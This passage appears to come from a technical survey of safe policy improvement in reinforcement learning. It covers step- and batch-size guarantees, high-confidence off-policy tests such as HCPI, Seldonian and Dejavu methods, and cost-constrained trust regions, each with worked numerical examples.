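| Softmax with a neural network | Depends on the network | Relaxed version at best, with bounded parameters | Falls as the class gets richer |
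| Gaussian, fixed $\sigma$ | Only with clipped actions | Yes, if the visited states vary enough | Depends on the features |
| Cauchy | Yes, if the features are bounded | Yes, if the feature map has full row rank | Depends on the features |

If the assumptions about exploration and richness fail, the agent may settle on a mediocre policy, but it stays within its limits. If $L$ is too small or the starting policy was never safe, the agent can break the limits even while its calculated margin is positive.

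## Step and batch sizes that never make the policy worse

The designer controls two quantities in the lower bound on the next policy's return: how far the parameters move and how many trajectories are used to estimate the gradient. If the guaranteed change in return is never negative, no update makes the policy worse. Researchers first showed this for an algorithm that doesn't follow gradients.

### Mixing the old policy with a better one

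Policy iteration estimates the value of every action under the current policy, then switches to the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. With exact values the switch never lowers the return, but with estimated values it can lower it sharply. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, cite a bound on this drop. If returns are scaled between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound allows a drop of up to 0.9 from value errors of 0.05.

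Their alternative, Conservative Policy Iteration, goes only a small part of the way. At each time step the new policy follows the greedy policy $\pi'$ with probability $\beta$ and the old policy $\pi$ otherwise:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}=(1-\beta)\,\pi+\beta\,\pi'.$$

Until the agent takes its first action from $\pi'$, it visits the same states as before, and there it can estimate the average advantage $\mathbb{A}$ of $\pi'$ over $\pi$. After that action it may reach states where $\pi'$ is a bad guide, but it only suffers from this if it follows $\pi'$ again. The benefit is therefore proportional to $\beta$ and the possible harm to $\beta^2$. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and $R$,

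$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{A}-\frac{2\beta R}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

The best choice is $\beta=(1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/(4R)$, which guarantees a gain of $\mathbb{A}^2/(8R)$. For $R=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and an advantage of 0.1, the new policy follows the greedy one only once in 400 steps on average, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. *Safe Policy Iteration*, a later paper in the same line of work, gives the general reason for making such small changes. Similar policies visit similar states, and this makes the action values of one a good predictor of the other's performance.

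The guarantee may not hold on a real machine, because it covers the return from starting states that the designer chooses. Kakade and Langford recommend a broad distribution of these states, so that the agent learns about states it would rarely reach by itself. They acknowledge that an update cannot in general improve both this return and the return from the real starting states at once. Using the real starting distribution throughout would make the guarantee cover the real return, but it weakens their bound on how good the final policy is.

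### Step sizes for gradient updates

Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta applied the idea to gradient updates in *Adaptive Step–Size for Policy Gradient Methods* (2013). For Gaussian policies with a linear mean, they turned a bound based on the distance between two policies into a quadratic function of the step size. The safe step is the step size that maximizes this function.

They tested it on a standard control problem in which the agent has to bring a number $s$ to zero using small actions. The action $a$ shifts $s$ to $s+a$ (plus some noise), the reward is $-\tfrac12(s^2+a^2)$, and the policy draws $a$ from a normal distribution with mean $\theta s$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The best $\theta$ is about $-0.6$. With exact gradients and $\sigma=1$, a fixed step size of $10^{-4}$ came within 0.01 of the best $\theta$ after 499 updates, $10^{-5}$ took 5,120 and $10^{-3}$ diverged. The computed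 step took 3,279 updates, so it was slower than the best fixed step. But at $\sigma=1.25$, the fixed step of $10^{-4}$ diverged, while the computed step took 1,838 updates.

With estimated gradients, learning stopped early because the safe step size fell to zero once the error bound on the gradient exceeded the estimate. Starting from $\theta=0$, learning with the GPOMDP estimator reached $-0.22$ with 10,000 trajectories per estimate and $-0.46$ with 500,000. The second run took 83,983 updates, or about 42 billion simulated trajectories, for a policy with one parameter.

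Papini, Pirotta and Restelli made the batch size adjustable too in *Adaptive Batch Size for Safe Policy Gradients* (2017). They first measured how often updates improve the policy when the step size and batch size are fixed. Each run used one million trajectories on nearly the same task and started at $\theta=-0.55$, close to the best value of $-0.59$. The table gives the share of updates that did not lower the return, for $\sigma=1$.

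| Step size | 100 trajectories per batch | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 50.4% | 37.4% | 24.2% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 46.1% | 27.0% | 100% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 39.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 86.0% | 100% | 100% |

At the largest step size, more data gave worse results. The likely reason is overshooting, which accurate gradients don't prevent. An engineer probably couldn't have guessed in advance which combinations of step and batch size would work well.

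Papini and colleagues chose the step and batch sizes that maximize the guaranteed improvement per trajectory, because each trajectory on a real system takes time. The best step size is then constant, and the batch size grows as the gradient shrinks. In runs of 30 million trajectories, every update improved the policy, even when they set the permitted failure probability to 95 percent. They suggest using such high values to speed up learning. This is reasonable advice for that task, but it relies on the bounds being loose, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will be loose on other tasks.

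Both theorems also have a gap, because they base the step size on the estimated gradient but assume the update follows the exact gradient, which the agent doesn't have. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli closed this gap in 2022 with the Safe Policy Gradient algorithm (SPG), which also works for any smoothing policy.

### Deriving the safe step and batch

With an exact gradient $g=\nabla J(\theta)$ and the update $\theta'=\theta+\alpha g$, the smoothness constant $L$ gives

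$$J(\theta')-J(\theta)\;\ge\;\alpha\|g\|^2-\frac{L}{2}\alpha^2\|g\|^2 .$$

The right-hand side is positive for every step size below $2/L$ and largest at $\alpha=1/L$, where the guaranteed gain is $\|g\|^2/(2L)$.

Now suppose the agent has only an estimate $\hat g$ from $N$ trajectories. With probability at least $1-\delta$ its error is at most $e=\varepsilon(\delta)/\sqrt N$, where $\varepsilon(\delta)$ is a known function of the failure probability. The agent moves along $\hat g$, so the first-order gain is $\alpha\langle\hat g,g\rangle$. In the worst case the whole error points against the step, which leaves $\langle\hat g,g\rangle\ge\|\hat g\|(\|\hat g\|-e)$. Hence

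$$J(\theta')-J(\theta)\;\ge\;\alpha\|\hat g\|\big(\|\hat g\|-e\big)-\frac{L}{2}\alpha^2\|\hat g\|^2 .$$

For a fixed batch, the best step size is $\frac1L(1-e/\|\hat g\|)$, which guarantees a gain of $(\|\hat g\|-e)^2/(2L)$. If the error bound $e$ is as large as the estimate's norm $\|\hat g\|$, no positive step is guaranteed to be safe, and the 2013 method stops.

A larger batch reduces $e$, but each further trajectory helps less. Write $x=e/\|\hat g\|$ for the relative error. The batch size is then $\varepsilon(\delta)^2/(x^2\|\hat g\|^2)$, so the guaranteed gain per trajectory is proportional to $x^2(1-x)^2$. This is largest at $x=\tfrac12$, when the error bound is exactly half the length of the estimate. Substituting gives

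$$\alpha=\frac{1}{2L},\qquad N\ge\frac{4\,\varepsilon(\delta)^2}{\|\hat g\|^2},\qquad J(\theta')-J(\theta)\ge\frac{\|\hat g\|^2}{8L}.$$

Take $L=200$ and $\varepsilon(\delta)=10$, so the step size is 0.0025.

| Estimated gradient norm | Trajectories needed | Guaranteed gain | Gain per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.000625 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1 | 40,000 | 0.00000625 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

When the gradient is ten times smaller, an update needs a hundred times as many trajectories and yields a hundredth of the gain, so progress per trajectory falls by a factor of 10,000.

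### How SPG decides when to stop collecting

The formula for $N$ is circular, because the agent needs $\hat g$ to work out how many trajectories to collect and needs the trajectories to compute $\hat g$. SPG gets around this by collecting data in small portions:

1. Run the current policy for one more trajectory, or a small group of them.
2. Average the gradient estimates from all the trajectories collected since the last update.
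3. Compare the number of trajectories so far with $4\varepsilon(\delta)^2/\|\hat g\|^2$, using the latest average and a share of the failure probability set aside for this check.
4. If there are enough, update the parameters with step size $1/(2L)$. Otherwise collect more.

In the example, an agent that estimates a gradient norm of 0.5 from its first 400 trajectories keeps collecting, because that norm requires 1,600. If the estimate settles at 0.5, the agent updates after about 1,600 trajectories, or somewhat later because $\varepsilon(\delta)$ rises slowly with the number of checks.

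The theorem guarantees that update $k$ raises the return by at least $\|\hat g\|^2/(8L)$ with probability at least $1-\delta_k$. It requires an unbiased gradient estimator, a smoothing policy and an exponential tail bound on the estimation error. The agent collects data with only the current policy, so the guarantee does not need to cover perturbed copies separately.

The expected batch size is finite as long as the true gradient isn't zero. If it is zero, with high probability the condition in step 3 never holds, and the agent keeps running its current policy indefinitely. A policy far from the best one can have a gradient close to zero, as in the earlier toy example. In a more extreme example from Kakade and Langford, a chain of 50 states where two of the three actions lead away from the goal, a policy that chooses actions at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal. Before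 then, every sensible estimate of the gradient is zero, so SPG would keep sampling.

### The linear-quadratic experiment

The experiments compared SPG with the 2017 algorithm, over five runs each, on a version of the control task above. States and actions were between −1 and 1, each trajectory had ten steps, $\gamma=0.9$, $\sigma=1$, and the parameter started at zero. The experiments used the improved smoothness constant, about 200 here, and an overall failure probability of 0.05. The expected return has a closed form in this task, so policy improvement could be checked without relying on noisy measurements.

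Every update of both algorithms improved the policy, and SPG learned faster. Its batches were mostly larger, but its step size was usually more than 100 times that of the older method. A variant of SPG that doubled the step size to $1/L$ improved faster at first but ended with lower performance. With the same batch rule, $1/L$ is the largest constant step size that is still safe, and its guaranteed improvement is zero.

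The value $\varepsilon(\delta)=10$ in the worked example was very favourable. For this task's settings, the rigorous bound for Gaussian policies with the GPOMDP estimator is about 990 at $\delta=0.05$. With a gradient norm of 1, the agent then needs nearly four million trajectories, and more once it divides $\delta$ among its updates and checks. This policy has only one parameter, and the required batch size grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

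### Allowing a limited drop

Many applications can tolerate a small loss. Under a relaxed baseline constraint, every new policy must achieve only some percentage of the trusted policy's return. A milestone constraint sets the percentage relative to the best return the agent has reached so far. At 90 percent, an agent that has reached a return of 50 may fall to 45 but no further, and if it later reaches 60 the floor rises to 54. Measuring from the best return prevents losses from accumulating. If each policy only had to reach 90 percent of the previous one, ten updates could take the return down to 35 percent of where it began. (Percentages like these make sense only for positive returns. Ninety percent of −10 is −9, which would demand an improvement.)

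Let $\Delta$ be the drop that the constraint allows at the current update. With a step size of $1/L$, the lower bound on the change in return is at least $-\Delta$ whenever

$$\frac{\varepsilon(\delta)}{\sqrt N}\;\le\;\frac{\|\hat g\|}{2}+\frac{L\Delta}{\|\hat g\|}.$$

With $L=200$, $\varepsilon(\delta)=10$ and a gradient norm of 0.1, strict improvement takes 40,000 trajectories, but allowing the return to drop by up to $\Delta=0.001$ reduces this to 24. The right-hand side also never falls below $\sqrt{2L\Delta}$, so 250 trajectories are enough for this $\Delta$ whatever the gradient norm. Under strict improvement, the batch size grows without limit as the agent approaches an optimum.

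The agent can't measure its current return exactly, so it has to use a cautious estimate when it computes $\Delta$. For a milestone constraint, it must also overestimate its best past return. These estimates can be wrong, so part of the allowed failure probability has to cover them.

SPG was tested with milestone constraints on cart-pole, a standard simulated task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent earns 1 for each step until the pole falls, up to 100 steps. The tests used a softmax policy that initially chose actions at random, a failure probability of 0.2, a step size of $1/L$ and three levels of strictness. The baseline was plain GPOMDP with the same step size, a fixed batch of 100 trajectories and no guarantee.

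Looser constraints led to faster learning. In the run plotted against its threshold, the return never fell below 90 percent of its previous best. The batch size seemed to settle at a constant value, which fits the ceiling derived above. But plain GPOMDP, which lacks the safeguard, didn't oscillate noticeably either, and the researchers concluded that their settings were still too conservative. The experiment therefore can't show that the adaptive batches prevented any harm, since the small step size was apparently enough to keep plain GPOMDP stable.

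### From "never worse" to "safe"

The SPG paper argues that monotonic improvement keeps the agent safe if the first policy is safe and the reward encodes all the danger. Subtracting a penalty for harm from the reward is not enough to meet the second condition.

Suppose a robot arm earns 1 for each part it assembles and loses 10 for each collision, with a limit of 2 expected collisions. The first policy assembles 20 parts with 1 collision, for a return of 10. An update leads to 40 parts and 2.5 collisions, which raises the return to 15 but breaks the limit.

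The argument works only if every policy with at least the starting return is safe. A large enough penalty can ensure this. If the arm can assemble at most 100 parts, a penalty of 80 per collision is enough. The starting return is then $20-80=-60$, and even a policy that assembles all 100 parts can't match it with more than 2 collisions. However, the larger penalty slows learning. If one step can bring at most one part or one collision, the largest reward in absolute value rises from 10 to 80. Both $L$ and $\varepsilon(\delta)$ grow in proportion, so the step size shrinks to an eighth, and the same gradient norm requires 64 times as many trajectories.

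*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) treats the task return and a risk measure as two separate objectives and projects the update onto directions that improve both. Under a smoothness assumption, it proves that a single step of bounded size raises the return and lowers the risk, so a policy that starts below a limit on that risk measure stays below it. The angle between the two gradients affects only the size of the improvement. But requiring risk to fall at every step is stricter than enforcing a limit, because an agent well below the limit can't accept more risk to earn more reward.

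### Critics and deep policies

Most policy gradient methods used in practice have a critic, a learned estimate of the value function that makes the gradient estimate less noisy. SPG's proof doesn't cover methods with a critic, because the critic's errors can bias the gradient estimate, and more trajectories don't remove the bias. If the bias may be as large as 0.1, the agent can't bring its error bound below half the gradient norm once that norm is under 0.2, however much data it collects.

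*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) starts from policy iteration, where errors in value estimates, especially overestimates, distort the greedy update. It adds a method called RPI to two widely used deep RL algorithms, DQN (which acts greedily on learned values) and DDPG (which trains a policy using a critic). On classical control tasks, the modified versions consistently kept their lower-bound guarantee and performed at least as well as all the baselines. A lower bound is a weaker guarantee than monotonic improvement, because performance can fall and still stay above it.

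For deep policies, the difficult part is determining $L$. A Gaussian policy whose mean comes from a neural network is smoothing if the network's first and second derivatives with respect to its weights stay bounded in every state. The SPG paper suggests smooth activation functions such as tanh to keep these derivatives bounded, but leaves open how the architecture affects the constants.

Recent work on language models assumes such bounds or restricts the policy class. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) studies the training that follows a model's initial training on text. It proves that no update lowers the regularized objective if the gradients are exact and the step size is at most $1/L$. The proof uses the exact-gradient argument above, so it does not account for the sampling noise that makes SPG's batches so large.

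*Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) introduces CAPO, which uses second-order approximations to predict how much a candidate update will change the return and how far it will move the policy. The paper proves that the return doesn't fall if the curvature is bounded, every candidate step is short, and the acceptance threshold is high enough relative to the permitted movement. The right threshold depends on a constant $C$. An engineer can compute the smoothness constant for a linear Gaussian policy, but a usable bound on curvature is much harder to obtain for a large network.

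## Testing a proposed policy on existing data before running it

Testing a policy before deployment doesn't require a smoothness constant. The agent can propose a new policy in any way, including by a gradient step of any size, but it runs the policy only if existing data show with high confidence that the policy is good enough. Until then, the agent keeps running the current policy, so a rejected proposal does no harm.

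Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, designed the best-known procedure of this kind (HCPI). The user chooses a minimum return $J_{\min}$, such as the estimated return of the current policy, and a failure probability $\delta$. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Set a fifth of the trajectories aside for proposing and keep the other four fifths for testing.
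2. Use the first part to search for one promising policy.
3. Use the second part to compute a lower bound on that policy's return that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.
4. Return the policy if the bound is at least $J_{\min}$. Otherwise answer "no solution found".

For a cost limit, step 3 computes an upper bound on $J_C$ and step 4 compares it with $d$.

### Estimating a return without running the policy

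The test trajectories come from the current policy $\pi$, but step 3 needs the return of the proposed policy $\pi'$. Importance weights, the probability ratios mentioned earlier, correct for the difference. The unknown transition probabilities cancel in the ratio:

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

Multiplying each trajectory's return by its weight gives an estimate with the right average, because

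$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[w(\tau)R(\tau)\big]=\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\pi)\,\frac{P(\tau\mid\pi')}{P(\tau\mid\pi)}\,R(\tau)=J(\pi').$$

In the one-step task where action A has a reward of 1 and action B a reward of 0, the current policy picks each action half the time, and the proposed policy picks A 80 percent of the time. A trajectory with A has weight $0.8/0.5=1.6$, so half the weighted returns are 1.6 and the other half are 0. Their average is 0.8, which is the proposed policy's expected return.

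The current policy must give some probability to every action that the proposed policy might take. Otherwise, the estimate will leave out any harm from actions that the current policy never takes.

### Why long episodes defeat the test

The weight is a product with one factor per time step, so it can become very large. Suppose an episode has 50 steps with a choice of two actions at each, and the proposed policy raises the probability of one action from 0.5 to 0.6. The factor is 1.2 when the agent takes that action and 0.8 otherwise. If the agent takes it at every step, the weight is $1.2^{50}\approx 9{,}100$. An episode with 25 of each action has a weight of 0.36.

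Such extreme trajectories are very rare, but a bound that relies on the range of the data has to allow for them. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 150 trajectories to estimate an ordinary return between 0 and 1 to within 0.1 at $\delta=0.05$, but about 12 billion if the weighted returns can reach 9,100.

HCPI therefore caps the weighted returns. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, let $Y_i=\min\{w(\tau_i)R(\tau_i),\,c\}$ for some cap $c$. Let $\bar Y$ be the average of the $n$ capped values and $s$ their standard deviation. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

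$$J(\pi')\;\ge\;\bar Y-s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

The second term on the right allows for the ordinary spread of the data, and the third for rare large values the sample may have missed. The algorithm chooses the cap $c$ using a twentieth of the test data and computes the bound on the rest, so the choice can't bias the result.

Suppose that $c=10$, $\bar Y=0.7$, $s=1.2$ and $\delta=0.05$, and that the proposed policy needs a return of at least 0.5. With 1,000 trajectories, the bound is $0.7-0.103-0.086=0.511$, so the policy passes. With 500, the bound drops to 0.38 and it fails. Without an effective cap, at $c=9{,}100$, the last term alone would be 78 with 1,000 trajectories.

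However, capping discards part of the return. In the 50-step example, if every trajectory has a return of 1, a cap of 10 keeps about 92 percent of the proposed policy's return. If the policy instead picks its favoured action 80 percent of the time, the cap keeps only about 6 percent, so even a perfect policy would fail almost any test.

Although capping returns can only make the test stricter, capping costs makes a dangerous policy look safer. One way to avoid this is to use $C_{\max}-C(\tau)$ as the return, where $C_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the cost of any trajectory. This return is never negative, and a lower bound on its average gives an upper bound on the cost return.

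Another option is to reduce the noise with a doubly robust estimator, which adds predictions from a learned model and uses the importance weights only to correct the model's errors. In an experiment in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the estimator led to much larger improvements than plain importance sampling, mainly because the test based on plain importance sampling couldn't accept a policy very different from the current one.

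### Why the test data must stay apart

If the agent uses the same data to propose and test a policy, it tends to pick one that looks better on those data than it really is. By the union bound, testing two candidates can raise the chance of approving an unsafe policy from $\delta$ to as much as $2\delta$, and searching through thousands of parameter settings can raise it much further. HCPI avoids this by testing only the final policy from the search, on separate data.

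The search can still take the test into account. It uses the number of test trajectories to predict the bound each candidate would get, and looks for the best policy that seems likely to pass. With little data, these predictions are often too optimistic. One version of HCPI therefore considers only mixtures of the original policy and a new one, much as Conservative Policy Iteration does, and chooses how much weight to give the new one by cross-validation on the proposal data.

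### The Mountain Car experiment

Thomas and colleagues tested HCPI on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They set $\delta$ to 0.05 and $J_{\min}$ to the estimated return of the initial policy, and averaged the results over 100 trials.

With 50 trajectories, the bound above never allowed a change of policy. With 900, it allowed a safe improvement, and the cross-validated version needed only 400. With 5,000, the algorithm moved directly to an optimal policy.

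They also tried two less cautious tests, Student's t-test and a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Both needed fewer trajectories, and the bootstrap needed the fewest. But both rely on approximations that can be inaccurate for small or skewed samples, so their error rate may exceed $\delta$. On artificial data with a heavy upper tail and an allowed error rate of 5 percent, the concentration bound made no errors in 100,000 trials at any sample size, while the bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5 percent. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses the t-test to accept or reject ordinary policy gradient updates.

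### Algorithms that may answer "no solution found"

HCPI treats a low return as the only kind of harm. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the idea to any harm that the user can measure, and to other kinds of machine learning. They named the framework Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. A Seldonian algorithm $a$ takes data $D$ and returns a solution $a(D)$ such that

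$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta ,$$

where $g$ is the user's measure of undesirable behaviour. Setting $g=J_C-d$ gives the cost limit used here. The probability is over the data, so the condition applies to the algorithm and not to any one policy. If an engineer could repeat the whole procedure on many fresh datasets, it would return an unsafe policy in at most a fraction $\delta$ of them.

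An algorithm can always meet this condition by returning "no solution found", so the guarantee doesn't ensure any improvement. On a running system, this result means keeping the current policy, which may itself be unsafe.

The reinforcement learning experiment tested insulin dosing for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A new dosing policy must not make low blood sugar more common than it was under the initial policy. Over 200 trials, a comparison algorithm that only penalized low blood sugar in its reward often proposed policies that broke this constraint. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data, or roughly 30 to 150 one-day trajectories.

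According to the supplement, this algorithm is quasi-Seldonian, the paper's term for algorithms that rely on reasonable but false assumptions, such as that an average is normally distributed. Its lack of safety violations is therefore an experimental result, not a theoretical guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same data split and safety test to language models.

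### What repeated testing does to the guarantee

An agent that keeps learning needs a new test for every update. The 2015 paper incorrectly bounded the chance of at least one bad policy in $k$ updates by $2\delta$. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound to $k\delta$. At $\delta=0.05$, this bound reaches 1 after 20 updates and guarantees nothing, unless the agent divides $\delta$ among the updates.

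Reusing test data can bias later tests. The first test decides which policy runs next, and that policy collects the data for the next proposal. The old test data have therefore influenced the new proposal, so testing it on them can give a biased result. One incremental version of HCPI avoids this by discarding its test data whenever it accepts a policy. Thomas and colleagues nevertheless recommend a version that keeps the data, because they expect the benefit of a larger test set to outweigh the small bias. The proof covers this version only up to the first change of policy, but its error rate in their Mountain Car runs was below 0.6 percent.

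With a fixed $J_{\min}$, every accepted policy has to meet the same standard. If each new version only has to pass a test against the current one, losses can accumulate when there are several objectives, as *TAME* (2026) shows for systems that repeatedly edit their own prompts. *TAME* proposes testing against a reference that stays fixed or rises only when the system sets a new record.

### Recent gates on continuing updates

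An agent can test several candidate policies by widening the bounds until they hold for all the candidates at once. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks with one decision at a time, such as diagnosing a patient. In each round, the agent updates its policy and considers a fixed set of variants, some more cautious than others. It chooses among those whose upper bound on risk is below the limit, or uses a known safe policy if none qualify.

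The experiments include breast cancer diagnosis, where the limit was a 4 percent rate of missed cancers and each round was allowed to exceed it with probability up to 0.1. The method met this target over 500 runs. However, the theorem is asymptotic, so it gives no guarantee for any particular amount of data. It also covers each round separately, so the risk of exceeding the limit still adds up over rounds.

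*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) is closer to HCPI. Its method chooses all candidate policies before drawing fresh trajectories from the current policy, and replaces the current policy only if a lower bound on some candidate's improvement is positive.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proves a safety guarantee for tasks with many steps and an unlimited number of updates. Its method, Dejavu, trains each candidate in a simulator and tests it on trajectories that the current policy produced on the real system. An inaccurate simulator makes candidates fail the test more often but doesn't weaken the guarantee. Dejavu weights each cost only by the probability ratios up to that cost's time step, since later actions can't affect it.

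The test works like a series of bets that the candidate is safe. Let $Y_n$ be the weighted cost of trajectory $n$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $m$ be the limit on the same scale, less a small allowance for costs after the trajectory ends. The agent starts with a capital of $K_0=1$ and updates it by

$$K_n=K_{n-1}\big(1+\lambda_n(m-Y_n)\big),$$

where it chooses the stake $\lambda_n\ge0$ before it sees $Y_n$ and keeps it small enough that the capital can't become negative. If the candidate's true average cost is above the limit, every bet is unfavourable. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.05$, the agent accepts the candidate once its capital reaches 20. It can check after every trajectory without splitting $\alpha$ among the checks, as the SPG algorithm has to.

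Dejavu also wastes less of its failure probability over a long sequence of updates. When a candidate passes its test, that test's share of the probability becomes available to later tests. This is valid because the proof only has to account for the first unsafe policy accepted. Every policy accepted before it was safe, so those tests did not use up their shares. In an unbroken run of successes, the share available to each test approaches about 65 percent of the total instead of shrinking to zero. After a failure, the next candidate can be tested on the same data, but only if neither those data nor the test results were used to train or choose it.

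Tangri and Calliess compared Dejavu with HCPI on three simulated tasks, with 20 runs each and a deliberately optimistic simulator. Dejavu was allowed a total failure probability of 0.1, including 0.025 for the initial policy. It stayed within this limit on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. HCPI was also safe, but they report that it "barely moves at all", even though each of its tests was allowed a failure probability of 0.075. A method that deployed policies from the simulator without testing them was also safe, but only after tuning on the real system.

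The theorem requires that no weight exceed the cap, a condition the experiments didn't meet. Dejavu caps its weights at about 2.7, which a ratio of 1.2 exceeds after six steps in a row. If no weight exceeded the cap, the capped weights would average 1. In the experiments they averaged 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98, so the test underestimated costs to some extent on every task.

The possible error is large. The task with the average of 0.80 was a simulated running robot with a speed limit. Its cost limit was 5, and the highest possible cost return was 100. If the missing 20 percent were spread evenly over the time steps and always fell on the costliest trajectories, the test would underestimate the cost return by 20. The policies' measured costs suggest that the real error was much smaller, but in that case the evidence for their safety comes from those measurements rather than the theorem.

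## Trust regions with cost limits

Trust-region methods avoid the huge importance weights of long episodes by keeping only the probability ratio for the current action. This makes the estimate much less noisy, but the estimate is biased because it ignores how the new policy changes which states the agent reaches. To limit the bias, they keep each new policy inside a trust region, a set of policies close to the current one.

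### From one policy's data to another policy's cost

The theory starts from an exact formula, the performance difference identity. For cost returns,

$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

Here $d^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that the new policy visits, with later visits weighted less. The cost advantage $A_C^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the extra expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following the old policy $\pi$ there. Along a trajectory of the new policy, these extra costs add up to the difference between the two cost returns.

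The agent has no data from $d^{\pi'}$, because it hasn't run the new policy yet. Using the old policy's states instead gives a surrogate for the new cost return:

$$\tilde J_C(\pi')=J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

The surrogate omits the combined effect of changes to the policy in different states. For example, a robot enters a second room with probability 0.1 and, once there, acts carelessly with probability 0.1, at a cost of 1. Without discounting, its cost return is 0.01. A new policy raises both probabilities to 0.2, so the true cost return is 0.04. The surrogate adds 0.01 for the extra visits at the old rate of carelessness and 0.01 for the extra carelessness at the old rate of visits, so it predicts 0.03. The missing 0.01 is the product of the two changes, and an agent with a limit of 0.03 would wrongly accept the new policy.

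The error is second-order because, as *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it for rewards, the surrogate and the true return have the same value and gradient at the current policy. (Conservative Policy Iteration relies on the same fact.) To bound the error, Achiam and colleagues first bound how far the state distributions can drift apart:

$$\|d^{\pi'}-d^{\pi}\|_1\le\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi',\pi)[s]\big].$$

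The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in a state. In the example it is 0.1 in each room. Let $\varepsilon_C$ be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. Multiplying the drift by $\varepsilon_C/(1-\gamma)$ gives

$$\big|J_C(\pi')-\tilde J_C(\pi')\big|\le\frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi',\pi)[s]\big].$$

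Earlier bounds of this type used the largest divergence in any state. Achiam and colleagues' bound averages the divergence over the states that the current policy visits, which the agent can estimate from its own trajectories. The agent still can't observe $\varepsilon_C$, which is a maximum over all states, including ones it has never visited.

### A safe update that hardly moves

Trust-region algorithms usually measure the distance between policies by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, it is the squared difference of their means divided by $2\sigma^2$. Pinsker's inequality, $D_{TV}\le\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, converts the bound. With $\bar D$ for the average KL divergence over the current policy's states, the agent can choose the policy that maximizes

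$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]-\kappa\sqrt{\bar D}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde J_C(\pi')+\kappa_C\sqrt{\bar D}\le d,$$

where $\kappa_C=\sqrt2\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$ and $\kappa$ is the same expression for reward. The constraint places an upper bound on the true cost below the limit, so the new policy is feasible. The objective is a lower bound on the gain in return. Since the agent can always keep its current policy, for which the objective is zero, the best available gain is never negative. An agent that starts from a feasible policy therefore gets both monotonic improvement and safe exploration.

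Guaranteeing the cost limit this way requires tiny steps. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon_C=1$, the coefficient $\kappa_C$ is about 14,000. If the margin is 2 and the surrogate predicts no rise in cost, the KL divergence may be at most $2\times10^{-8}$. For a Gaussian policy with fixed $\sigma$, that lets the mean action move by about 0.0002 standard deviations. The true $\varepsilon_C$ shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one, so this calculation overstates the danger, but an agent that doesn't know $\varepsilon_C$ can't safely use this fact to take larger steps.

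Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015 for problems without cost limits, drops the penalty and maximizes the average advantage subject only to $\bar D\le\delta$. In this literature, $\delta$ is the size of the trust region, not a failure probability. At $\delta=0.01$, the mean action of the Gaussian policy can move by 0.14 standard deviations, 700 times as far. TRPO steps usually improve the policy in practice, but the theorem now guarantees only that the return falls by no more than $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward counterpart of $\varepsilon_C$.

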